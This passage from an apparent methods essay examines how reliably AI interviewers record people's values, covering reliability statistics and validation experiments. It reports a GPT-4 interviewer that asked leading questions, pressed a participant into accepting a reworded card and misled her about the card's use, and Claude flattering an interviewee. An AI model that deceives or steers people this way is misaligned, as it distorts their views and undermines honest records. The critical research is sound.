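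The fifth step is easier to dispute, because hardly anyone has a lasting attitude to an 11-in-36 chance. Fischhoff himself expected people to have ready answers when they know an issue well and have lived with the consequences of earlier choices. The homework scenario only partly meets that standard. A mother who has argued about homework on many evenings probably knows what she looks for, but she has never had to decide what a chatbot should tell other parents.

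### Putting an old conviction into words

People sometimes reject three descriptions of what is bothering them before they accept a fourth. They must be comparing the descriptions with something, even if they could not have named it. Taylor, whose idea of strong evaluation lies behind the values card, held in his 1977 essay *What Is Human Agency?* that putting a conviction into words also shapes it, but that some wordings are more faithful than others. On this view, an interview can help to form a value and still describe it inaccurately.

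Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants came away with a better idea of what was important to them. Both views predict this, because participants would say so whether the interview had helped them put an existing conviction into words or helped them form a new one.

A randomised comparison would separate the two views better. Researchers could randomly assign participants to an interview that starts from a personal memory or one that starts from a person they admire, then ask everyone to rank the same short set of cards. If the interviews only report values, the two groups should rank the cards in the same way, because random assignment makes the groups alike. If the interviews help to form values, each group should favour the cards that its own interview tends to produce. Everyone needs to rank the same cards because people have many values, and the two interviews could bring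 out different ones without creating either.

Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, did something similar with political opinions. In December 2024 they randomly assigned 2,243 American adults to five versions of a survey on immigration and tariffs. One group answered only multiple-choice questions, and another also answered a fixed "why" question. The other three groups talked to an AI interviewer before, after or instead of answering the multiple-choice questions.

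The team used a language model to sort people's explanations into 41 reasons. About nine of these came up at clearly different rates depending on whether the AI interview came before or after the multiple-choice question, when chance alone would produce about two. Supporters of tariffs talked more about domestic production if they answered the multiple-choice question first, and more about protecting jobs if the interview came first. The order affected which reasons people mentioned, though many supporters may have believed in both reasons all along.

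### A card "only with fellow Christians"

The conversation with the participant who called abortion murder seems to contain both a conviction she brought with her and a value the interviewer largely supplied.

When the participant said she turned to the Bible for guidance, GPT-4 asked whether this made her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She said yes to both, in nearly the same words. These were leading questions, because they gave her an answer to agree with. GPT-4 wrote the card immediately afterwards, with a line about actions that "align" with the user's religious beliefs. GPT-4 had been using that word since its first reply, and the participant used it only after the leading question.

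When she objected to the card, the interviewer left it unchanged and narrowed the question until she agreed to the card "only with fellow Christians".

The interviewer also misled her about the card's purpose. It told her that the card would not guide ChatGPT's interactions with all users. But the trial aimed to build a shared set of values that could be used to train a model, and the researchers report that her value ended up in that set.

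The card preserves her belief that faith should guide people's decisions. But it leaves out her concern for others, the Bible, and the change of mind that she described as maturing in her faith. More seriously, under the card, ChatGPT should help "the user" keep to "their religious beliefs". If the user is Muslim, a model following this card would do what she had said would violate her own faith.

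Klingefjord and colleagues discuss her case in an appendix and consider it a success, because they think the process found what she attends to and produced a value much less ideological than her opening statement. They might add that "only with fellow Christians" describes a context, which their system stores separately from the value. The distinction is reasonable, but a language model wrote the contexts from the scenarios, in phrases such as "When advising someone in distress", so she could not add her own.

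They could also reply that the claim she defended is an ideological statement, and that the interview is designed to find the values behind such statements. But they define an ideological statement as one that aims to justify one social or political order over another, and someone can believe that only one religion leads to God without wanting any particular political order.

However this claim is classified, she stuck to it when the interviewer politely kept pressing her, which is good evidence that she held it before the interview. The idea that everyone should keep to their own religion looks more like a product of the interview, and that is the idea the card records.

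### What 89% endorsement can show

In the same trial, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process (a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale). The researchers also had a language model rate how ideological each person's first answer was, and compared this with how well people thought "the values you submitted and voted for" expressed what they cared about. They found no correlation, although they had thought strongly ideological people might find the process dishonest and suspect it of trying to convert them.

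The result fits the paper's explanation that the interview found the value behind each slogan, but it would also fit if most people accept a friendly summary of their views, whatever those views are. When nearly everyone gives a high rating, there is little variation for ideology to explain. The question also asked about values that participants had voted for, so someone could dislike their own card and still agree.

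For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues recruited two groups of 300 people to use Polis, a website where participants vote on each other's short statements. The AI interview scored higher on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy. This suggests that people preferred the interview as a process, but not that they would have noticed a wrong card.

*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that people confirm wrong records. The study randomly assigned 1,800 people to chatbots that asked follow-up questions and sorted the answers into categories during the conversation. The chatbots were moderately accurate, but they assigned people to some categories that did not apply, partly because respondents tended to agree with what the chatbot proposed. The paper calls this over-assignment slight. However,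 people may find it harder to reject a values card, which is several lines of sympathetic prose, than a category, which is usually short and easy to check. The chatbots date from before April 2025, when the study was submitted.

### Defending an answer one never gave

Choice-blindness experiments test whether people notice when someone has secretly changed their answers. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a paper survey on moral principles and current controversies. After participants filled it in, the researchers used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers, then asked them to explain their positions. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original answer.

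That figure counts everyone who missed at least one of the two changes, so it is higher than the share of reversals that went unnoticed. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people catch between a third and a half of such changes to their moral and political answers.

Wu tried the same trick with 50 people who were comparing pairs of AI replies. Four times, each participant had to justify a choice while looking at the reply they had rejected, labelled as their selection. They failed to object in 91% of the 200 cases. One participant chose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the one they had rejected as "specific and accurate" although it contained errors.

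People care much less about which of two chatbot replies is better than about their own values, so 91% is probably far too high an estimate for values cards. The study on moral opinions is a closer comparison, but a reversed answer on a form can be easy to miss, whereas interview participants have usually just spent several minutes discussing what is on their card. People can also stay silent about an error they have half noticed, which matters more. In Wu's study, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some wrote justifications that fitted their original choice without mentioning that anything was wrong.

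A false record can also change the person. Wu cites earlier experiments in which secretly reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. If values cards work the same way, someone who accepts a slightly wrong card may come to hold the value on it and then endorse it sincerely.

Having a second language model check the card might not help. Wu tested whether fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, would stand by their earlier choices. Nine almost always corrected a calm false statement about which reply they had chosen. But when openly pressed to change their choices, the models typically did so about 91% of the time.

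### Showing people someone else's card

A simple control is missing, in which researchers show some participants their own card after the interview, show others a stranger's card, and ask everyone how well the card represents them. The psychologist Bertram Forer did something similar with personality tests in the 1940s. He gave all his students the same description and told each that it was based on their own answers. On average, they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5.

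How much researchers can learn from an endorsement depends on how often people endorse the wrong card. Suppose 89% endorse their own card and 80% would endorse a stranger's. An endorsement is then only 1.1 times as likely for the right card as for the wrong one, so it is almost no evidence that the card is right. If only 30% would endorse a stranger's card, the ratio is about three. Showing half of 500 participants their own card and the other half a stranger's would give roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 89% and 80%.

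It would be best to use several kinds of card, because a card about a completely different subject is too easy to reject.

| Card on the screen | What a high endorsement rate would suggest |
|---|---|
| The participant's own | Nothing, until researchers compare it with the other rates |
| Their own, with one line reversed | People approve the card as a whole without checking each line |
| A stranger's, from the same scenario | The cards are too general, or people are too agreeable |
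| A stranger's, from the opposite side of the issue | People agree with almost anything well written |

The trial already included a mild version of this control. Participants whose cards were merged saw an earlier person's card, and 95% felt it represented them well. But the software had picked those cards for their similarity, so the figure does not show how people would react to a clearly wrong card.

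This control would settle whether endorsement is evidence that a card belongs to its owner, but not whether the value existed before the interview, since people might pick out their own card only because they remember the conversation. Researchers could address that by asking participants to describe a difficult past decision before the interviewer says anything. Readers who don't know which card is whose could then judge which of two cards explains the decision better. Some participants would be approving false descriptions of themselves, so the researchers should also tell everyone afterwards which card was theirs.

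### How much an interviewer changes people's views

Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) that a language model can influence people without openly arguing with them. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a GPT-3 writing assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected both what people wrote and the views they gave in a survey afterwards.

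AI interviewers are usually told to stay neutral, so the experiment by Austin and colleagues is a better guide. Their interviewer was told not to ask leading questions or put words in people's mouths. Even so, people who explained their answer to a multiple-choice question to the AI were more likely to change it when asked again later in the survey than people who explained nothing, by 13 percentage points for immigration and 8 for tariffs. For people who got the fixed "why" question instead, the differences were 6 and 3 points, so part of the effect probably comes from having to give reasons.

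The changes were small on average and tended to move people away from the middle of the scale. For immigration, the shift was equivalent to one person in sixteen moving one step further from the middle of a seven-point scale. People who talked to the AI before seeing the multiple-choice question also supported legal status for undocumented immigrants more strongly, by about a third of a point, but their views on tariffs did not shift in this way. That group had also been asked to summarise their thoughts now that they had "thought it through", so the interviewer may not have caused the whole difference. Austin and colleagues say it is unclear whether the quick opinion or the considered one is the "true" attitude. For values, many people would prefer the considered one, provided the thinking was their own.

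Conversations can also change what people do without much changing how they explain the world. In July 2026, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, had some of about 4,000 American participants talk with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their finances. The assistant generally recommended spending less. Its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but hardly changed their explanations of what inflation is and where it comes from. Advice is more forceful than an interview, but the result suggests that researchers who only compare people's explanations before and after a conversation could miss an effect on their choices.

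Flattery is a subtler form of influence. One participant in Anthropic's later, much larger interview study published part of the conversation as *anthropic research subject #80,508*. Asked what they would do if AI took over their routine work, the participant said they wanted to be like the conductor of a symphony, arranging and mixing the music without playing every instrument. Claude called this "a powerful image", described the participant as a "conductor and composer", though they had not mentioned composing, and asked what it was about that role that mattered to them. Claude singled out one comparison for praise, then treated it as something the participant cared about. Human interviewers do this too, but their habits differ and might average out across a study, while a single model can repeat the same habit in tens of thousands of conversations.

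### Whether people are franker with a machine

An interviewer can also affect answers just by being there. *Would you tell an AI interviewer what you really think?* (Sarah O'Connor, The Irish Times, 2026) describes Britain's Skills and Employment Survey, which has used face-to-face interviews since the 1980s. In 2024, researchers also ran it online. Face to face, 14% of workers said they were dissatisfied with their jobs, compared with 23% online. Francis Green, one of the survey's researchers, attributes such gaps to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Part of the gap could also arise because different kinds of people agree to take part online.

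That survey compares a human interviewer to a form. For AI interviewers, O'Connor relies on small trials by Nesta, a British innovation agency. In the early trials, people gave short, thin answers, and some used ChatGPT to look up the "right" ones. Later versions let people reply with voice messages. Nesta's technology chief told O'Connor that people who distrusted AI kept their answers brief, while others found it less judgmental and easier to talk to than someone they had to look in the eye. If so, an AI interviewer would get fuller answers from some people and shorter ones from others, and an average could hide both effects. However, these are the impressions of someone who ran the trials, not measurements of honesty.

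People can find a machine easier to talk to and still not be fully honest with it. To check, researchers need something to compare the answers with, such as an official record, and nothing like that exists for values.

People's answers seem to depend a lot on what they think the AI will do with them. Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, reports an experiment with hundreds of online job seekers who recorded video interviews. Those who expected an AI to evaluate them admitted to more exaggeration than those who expected a person, and an analysis of their recordings found the same difference. When the researchers explained what the AI would look for and how it would rate people, the difference disappeared.

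Unlike job applicants, most people interviewed about their values have no obvious reason to exaggerate. But participants in the values trial knew from the opening message that they were helping to decide how ChatGPT should answer questions about abortion, so anyone who wanted their side to win had a reason to describe values that would help it.

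## Whether the same person gives the same values twice

If Ana repeated her interview about homework a month later, she might get a different card, and the two cards alone would not show why. She might have changed her mind, or just been in a worse mood. The interviewer might have asked about her own schooldays instead of her daughter's violin. A newer model might have replaced the old one, or someone else might have coded what she said.

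### Four sources of variation

Answers can vary because the person responds differently on another day, but also because the AI interviewer behaves differently on another run, since language models choose their words partly at random. Researchers can reduce this randomness by lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls it. But *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that repeat tests are still needed at a temperature of 0, because rounding in the computation and unannounced updates can also change the output.

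How much a model's answers vary between runs depends on the task. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered the same 44 questions about one scientific paper eight times. On a measure of textual similarity where 1 means identical, factual answers such as the publication reference averaged 0.92, but the average over all questions was 0.66. Writing a values card is much more open-ended than copying a reference. Some of the variation may be harmless rewording, but on a card a small change in wording can change what a person is said to attend to.

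The remaining sources are a change of model or prompt and a change of coder. Researchers can separate all four with a crossed design, which combines every option for one source with every option for the others. Suppose two models each give the same 100 people two short interviews on each of two days. Two coders then read every transcript and score how much the person cares about tradition, from 0 to 10.

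The researchers take two scores for the same person that differ in only one factor, such as the coder. They square the difference, halve it (because both scores contain error) and average over everyone. This estimates how much variance that factor adds. Changing the day or the model also means holding a new conversation, so they have to subtract the variance between runs from those estimates. The figures in this table are invented.

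| What differs between the scores | Half the average squared difference | Subtract | Variance from this source | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 0.2 | Nothing | 0.2 | 5% |
| Run | 0.4 | Nothing | 0.4 | 10% |
| Day, and therefore run | 1.0 | 0.4 for the run | 0.6 | 15% |
| Model, and therefore run | 1.2 | 0.4 for the run | 0.8 | 20% |
| Person | 4.0 | 2.0 for all the other sources | 2.0 | 50% |

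Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between people, so a single interview here has a reliability of 0.50. A second interview on the same day with the same model would raise this only to 0.53. Holding it on another day with the other model would raise reliability to 0.65, because the errors from the day and the model would partly cancel out. The table leaves out any general tendency of a model to score everyone high. Such a tendency would not change the order of the people, but it would matter in a comparison of two groups interviewed by different models.

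Researchers who only check whether repeated runs agree can badly overestimate reliability. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows this with simulated model ratings of 120 written requests. Agreement between repeated runs with the same model and prompt was 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. But a single rating had a reliability of only 0.74 once the choice of model and prompt counted as a source of error. Five runs raised this to 0.78, while one run on each of three models raised it to 0.87. Kishore chose the amounts of error, so these figures illustrate the mistake but do not estimate its usual size. The simulation also included a bias in favour of long answers, which none of the reliability measures detected.

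*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analyzes real ratings from three models that judged whether 141 AI responses were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average rating, and disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording alone contributed less than 0.5%, but differences in how wording affected each judge contributed 12.4%. Differences between runs barely affected the average, because they cancel out over many responses, but they were a large source of error for individual responses. That error is relevant to values cards because each card describes one person.

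### Measuring agreement

The usual measure for scores is the *test-retest correlation*, the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. It shows whether people keep their places relative to each other. If everyone's score for tradition rose by two points, the correlation would still be 1, so researchers who care about the level of the scores also need to check it directly. *We Can Do Better*, a guide to developing attitude scales, describes retesting after two to four weeks. It warns that a widely reported event in between can change people's answers and lower the correlation even when nothing is wrong with the scale.

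For categories, researchers need to allow for agreement by chance. *Cohen's kappa* does this for two coders:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and a model from the GPT-6 family judge whether interview transcripts contained evidence about how people would resolve particular dilemmas. The two models agreed in 81% of cases. One found evidence 52% of the time and the other 46%, so they would have agreed in about 50% of cases by chance. Kappa is then (0.81 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.62. The published figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 0.63.

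Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, and the correction is largest when nearly everyone gives the same answer. In *The performance of the EQ-HWB-S as a measure of quality-of-life of caregivers*, 25 people filled in a questionnaire twice. On every question, more than 80% of them gave the same answer both times, yet kappa was between 0.38 and 0.61.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of coders, allows for missing scores, and can give small disagreements on a scale less weight than large ones.

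Values cards could be compared in the same way. If two cards from the same person expressed the same value 60% of the time, and cards from two strangers who discussed the same scenario did so 20% of the time, kappa would be 0.50. Without the comparison with strangers, 60% could mean that people are consistent or that the interviewer writes similar cards for everybody.

*Internal consistency* is how closely answers to several questions about the same thing agree. It can be measured in one sitting, usually with Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha. For k questions with an average correlation of r, the standardised version is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so three questions with an average correlation of 0.5 give 0.75.

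A values card has no such set of questions, but some AI interviews are scored on one. In *ConvScale*, which interviewed 18 people, an AI scorer picks out evidence for each item of a standard questionnaire and rates the items separately. Internal consistency could still be misleadingly high, because one model rates all the items and its overall assessment of the person may affect every rating.

### How unreliability limits a correlation

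Researchers often check an interview by correlating its scores with those from a questionnaire. Errors in either one lower the correlation, even when both measure the same value.

Suppose a person's interview score X is a true score T plus random error, and their questionnaire score Y is a true score U plus random error. The reliabilities are:

R<sub>X</sub> = Var(T) / Var(X) and R<sub>Y</sub> = Var(U) / Var(Y)

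Random errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. They make X and Y more spread out but do not affect how the two vary together, so Cov(X, Y) = Cov(T, U). A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations:

Corr(X, Y) = Cov(T, U) / (SD(X) · SD(Y))

From the definition of reliability, SD(X) = SD(T) / √R<sub>X</sub>, and likewise for Y. Substituting these gives:

Corr(X, Y) = Corr(T, U) · √(R<sub>X</sub> · R<sub>Y</sub>)

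If two measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, the observed correlation between them should not exceed √0.56, or about 0.75, because the true correlation cannot exceed 1. An observed correlation of 0.60 would then imply a true correlation of about 0.80.

The result depends heavily on which reliability goes into the formula. In the invented table, someone who only repeated runs would estimate the interview's reliability at 0.90, because they would count variance from the day, the model and the coder as real differences between people. With a questionnaire reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.60 would then suggest a true correlation of 0.71, and the interview would seem to miss much of what the questionnaire measures. With the full reliability of 0.50, the same observed correlation implies a true correlation of 0.95.

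The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. If people complete the interview and the questionnaire in one sitting, the same bad mood can affect both, and the observed correlation may exceed the ceiling the formula gives.

### The same kidney dilemmas over two weeks

The best evidence on whether people repeat their moral answers comes from studies of choices rather than interviews. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two online studies in which people decided which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, and in the larger study they appeared twice. The researchers shuffled the positions of the patients and the order of their characteristics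 to make the repeats harder to recognise. They analysed answers from 19 people in one study and 52 in the other, excluding anyone who had answered fewer than half of the questions.

Three of the repeated pairs were meant to be easy and three hard. In one hard pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. They also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards. Participants chose A 53% of the time.

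For each pair, the researchers counted how often people departed from the choice they made more often. In the larger study, this happened at most 1% of the time for easy pairs and 12 to 14% for hard ones. In the smaller study, the only pair that really divided people had a rate of 10%. The abstract gives a wider range for controversial pairs, 10 to 18%.

These rates understate the inconsistency, because someone who answered by coin flip all 20 times would depart from their more frequent choice only about 41% of the time. On the hard pairs, two answers picked at random from the same person would differ about one time in five.

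Consistency varied a lot from person to person. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer on any repeated pair. On the hard pairs, some always chose the same patient, while others split their choices evenly.

The best predictor of whether someone would depart from their usual choice was how close the decision was for that person. Boerstler and colleagues used all of each participant's choices to estimate how much weight that participant gave each characteristic, then scored both patients. The closer the two scores, the more often the participant switched. The number of differences between the patients did not explain the switching, because one easy pair differed in all five characteristics and people were still 99% consistent. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain it either, since people took longer when they departed from their usual choice.

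They also trained a separate statistical model on each session. In the larger study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. This small gap may slightly understate how consistent people are, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so contained less noise. Even an artificial participant that followed fixed rules perfectly reached only 89% agreement between sessions.

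Boerstler and colleagues conclude that one sitting may be enough when the answers are clear or when 80 to 90% consistency will do. For policies as serious as allocating kidneys, they recommend repeating the questions at different times. They also point out that difficult cases reveal the most about where a person draws the line but get the least stable answers, which is a problem for methods that learn values from choices. AI interviewers that look for hard choices or highly informative questions face the same problem.

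These results don't show that people's values change at these rates. Someone who cares about both dependants and years of life may find two patients equally deserving and pick a different one each time without any change in values. A card listing what a person attends to might be more stable than their choices, but this needs testing. The participants were mostly American and had no personal stake in the decisions.

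### When the interviewer's model changes

How well an AI interviewer works can depend a lot on its model. Wuttke and colleagues went back to GPT-4o after pre-tests in which GPT-5, though more capable in general, was a markedly worse interviewer with a prompt they had tuned for GPT-4o. They did not publish scores for the two models, so the size of the difference is unknown, as is whether a rewritten prompt would have fixed it. The finding fits Messing's result that the effect of a prompt depends on the model. Researchers should therefore treat a prompt and a model as one instrument, and test it again when either changes.

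Researchers can't always keep using the old model. Su and colleagues interviewed 20 people with DeepSeek-R1 in October 2025. The provider then withdrew R1, so they interviewed 26 more people with DeepSeek-V4 in September 2026. They also recruited the two groups differently, so any difference between the groups could come from the people, the date or the interviewer.

While both models are available, researchers can randomly assign participants to one or the other and measure the difference before switching. They can also have the new model write cards from old transcripts, but this tests only the card writing, since the new model might have asked different questions. Researchers can avoid forced changes by using models with downloadable weights, which Wuttke and colleagues consider good enough for typed interviews, though still behind the best closed models.

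### Repeating the interview itself

No published study seems to have used an AI to interview the same people about their values twice and compared the records. The closest work concerns personality. In *How well can an AI chatbot infer personality?* (2023), 1,444 students talked to a chatbot for 20 to 30 minutes, and researchers estimated their traits from features of what they wrote. The researchers obtained repeat data from 61 people and found the scores acceptably reliable overall. *Beyond Scales and Essays* also uses data collected from 189 people at two points in time, but its aim was to compare chatbot interviews with questionnaires and short essays. Both studies provide little evidence about values cards, because a trait score combines many small signals from a conversation, while a card depends on the few things the interviewer pursues.

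If the values trial by Klingefjord and colleagues interviewed its participants a second time, the software's check for duplicates could find a participant's own earlier card and make the two records look more alike than the conversations were. Researchers should therefore compare the cards as first drafted. Asking everyone to rate the same set of cards after each interview would also show whether their priorities had changed or a different value had simply come up.

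### When a change is error and when it is learning

A low test-retest correlation can result from real changes in what people value as well as from error. Someone who has spent the month between interviews caring for a sick parent may now value patience more, and a good interviewer should record that. A change is learning if it comes from experience or reflection and the person would stand by it, but error if it comes from something they would not accept as a reason, such as tiredness or the order of the questions.

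Choices alone rarely show which it is. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also trained a model on each session and divided participants by how stable their answers and their models were:

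| | Similar models across sessions | Changing models |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable answers** | 147 people | 49 people |
| **Unstable answers** | 55 people | 153 people |

People with stable answers came to rely on fewer characteristics over time. They may have grown tired and taken shortcuts, or worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices alone, and argue that researchers also need people's reasons. The 153 people who were unstable in both ways kept changing how much weight they gave each characteristic. Models trained on each person's choices were wrong about 16 percentage points more often for this group than for people who were stable in both ways.

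Asking people to explain why their values changed is risky, because the choice-blindness experiments showed that many people will justify an answer they never gave. It would be better to start the second interview by asking what has happened since the first, before showing either card. Readers who haven't seen the cards could then use the answers to predict which values had changed.

A third interview would help to separate error from lasting change. If people's values stay the same and only error varies, scores from any two interviews should correlate equally. If values gradually change, interviews further apart should correlate less. The sociologist David Heise used this in 1969 to derive a formula for reliability from three measurements:

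R = r<sub>12</sub> · r<sub>23</sub> / r<sub>13</sub>

If scores from three monthly interviews correlate at 0.60 one month apart and 0.50 two months apart, reliability is 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.50, or 0.72. Dividing 0.60 by 0.72 gives a correlation of about 0.83 between people's true scores from one month to the next. With only the first two interviews, a researcher would have seen 0.60 and might have attributed all of the instability to the instrument. The formula assumes that reliability stays constant and that people who change do not tend to drift back.

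The formula cannot show whether the first interview caused the change. To test that, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to skip the first interview, then compare both groups at the second. In the caregiver study, five of the 25 participants happened to have an interview between the two questionnaires. Excluding them did not change the overall reliability of 0.87, but five people are too few to rule out an effect.

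The cause of a change also determines which record to use. If two interviews differ only because of error, combining them gives a better estimate than either one alone. If the person has learned something, the later record should replace the earlier one. If the person is still undecided, the record should perhaps show that, which is hard to do on a card with one title and one list of things to attend to.

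## How accurate the recorded values are

An interviewer could give Ana the same card every month and be wrong every time. No one can observe a value directly, so researchers have to compare the card with something they can observe. They have mainly used the person's answers to a questionnaire, the judgement of experts who read the conversation, the work of human interviewers, and the person's behaviour. Each of these measures has its own errors, so a mismatch may not mean that the card is wrong. People's endorsement of their own cards can't yet serve as a fifth measure, because no one knows how often people endorse a wrong one.

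Most of this research tests scores on Schwartz's scales, predicted survey answers or whole transcripts. Hardly any of it tests values cards, so the results apply to cards only indirectly.

### A month of chat against 57 questions

Yun and colleagues tested how well a model could work out people's values from ordinary conversation. In 2025, twenty people in their twenties texted a chatbot called Day, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions were to chat like a good friend, and they did not mention values. On average, each person sent 159 messages over 24 days. The participants also filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. A language model then read each person's chats and answered all 57 items as it predicted that person would.

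The model gave the same rating as the person 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. On a six-point scale, two people answering at random would come within one point 44% of the time, so the 64% figure is only 20 points above chance. For the 19 values, the rank correlation between the model's scores and people's own was about 0.58, which Yun and colleagues call moderate.

Accuracy varied a lot between values. Measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large misses more heavily, the model did best on humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41), and poorly on tradition (0.15) and the stability of society (0.08). On freedom of thought, one of the two kinds of self-direction, kappa was only 0.01, even though the model came within a point 75% of the time. Most participants probably rated this value highly, so the model could be close for nearly everyone without distinguishing between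 them.

The model also systematically overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition, a bias that Yun and colleagues think it probably picked up from its training data. The chats may have contributed, because the model often assumed that participants didn't care about things they hadn't mentioned. One participant rated a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model rated it 2 on the grounds that the subject had never come up. Another rated being wealthy 5, and the model rated it 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. An interviewer instructed to ask about values could have asked about both, so these results probably underestimate how accurate a proper interview could be.

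Some mismatches came from the questionnaire. One woman realised she had misread several items about leadership, which the model had interpreted correctly. A Korean participant thought people from her country tend to choose the middle of a scale. Another hesitated over "secure and stable" because she wondered whether agreeing would make her sound like a Republican.

Participants then saw two unlabelled charts of their values, one from the questionnaire and one from the model. Fifteen of the 20 (75%) thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better, and the other five preferred the model's. If they had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. But participants had filled in the questionnaire themselves and may have recognised their own answers, which would have given its chart an advantage.

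### Thirteen convinced participants

By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. Their agreement doesn't measure the model's accuracy, because the question was about AI in general. They could have given the same answer whether the model had matched two thirds of their ratings or one third.

Participants had also read the model's reasons for its ratings, and people can accept a wrong rating if the reasons sound good. The man who had given national security a 5 read that he never talked about it and said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a value he held because the explanation was fluent. Yun and colleagues recognise this problem and distinguish perceived from actual alignment throughout.

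Another part of their study gives better evidence. Participants wrote questions they might ask to get to know a new friend, such as "What does love mean to you?" A model then answered each question in four ways, and participants rated from 1 to 6 how much each answer was like them, without knowing how the model had produced it.

| What the model worked from | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.83 |
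| The person's questionnaire scores | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the person's views | 2.27 |

This comparison resembles the missing control for values cards, in which people would rate a stranger's card. Participants could clearly tell answers based on their chats from answers built on random values, but the random-value answers still scored close to "somewhat like me". Some participants explained that those answers were pleasant and general enough to fit anybody. The chat-based answers also imitated each person's way of writing, which may explain part of their advantage.

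### What an accuracy of 85% means

People sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again, as the kidney experiments showed for moral choices, so a fair test needs to account for how often people give the same answer twice. The best-known attempt is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their life stories and their views on society. A language model then read each transcript and answered survey questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later.

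The original headline result was 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people reproduced their own answers, not the share of answers the model got right. If someone repeats 80 of her 100 answers two weeks later and the model gets 68 right, the ratio is 68/80, or 0.85.

A 2026 revision of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and reports the separate figures. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, participants repeated 79.5% of their answers. The third column is the model's accuracy divided by that 79.5%. The last column shows how far each method got from the accuracy of a simple guess towards the same 79.5%.

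| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers | Ratio to 79.5% | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographics, such as age and gender | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |

The ratio makes every method look better than it is, because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 0.75 without any information about the individual. By the measure in the last column, the interview provided about half of what there was to learn. That is a substantial gain and much more than demographics provided, but readers who see "85%" or "87%" will probably assume the interview did better.

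The ratio can exceed 1. Suppose someone gives her usual answer to yes-or-no questions 90% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. If she answers the same question twice, her answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that always predicted her usual answer would be right 90% of the time, so its ratio would be 1.10 (0.90 / 0.82).

According to the revision, the interview transcripts contained direct answers to about one in ten of the survey questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For the rest, the model presumably relied on general knowledge about similar people. Removing a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points, and replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it by 0.7. This is encouraging for short records such as values cards, although a values card describes a single value, while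 those summaries condensed a whole life story.

Critics have objected that such predictions resemble a stereotype more than the person. Park and colleagues tested for several distortions that Peng and colleagues had reported. When the model was given only demographics, its answers matched the actual person's 61% of the time, but matched those it gave with no information about the person 75% of the time. Adding the interview and survey answers reversed this, with 73% matching the person's answers and 64% matching the no-information answers. The simulated population still varied too little, and its attitudes were too consistent with one another.

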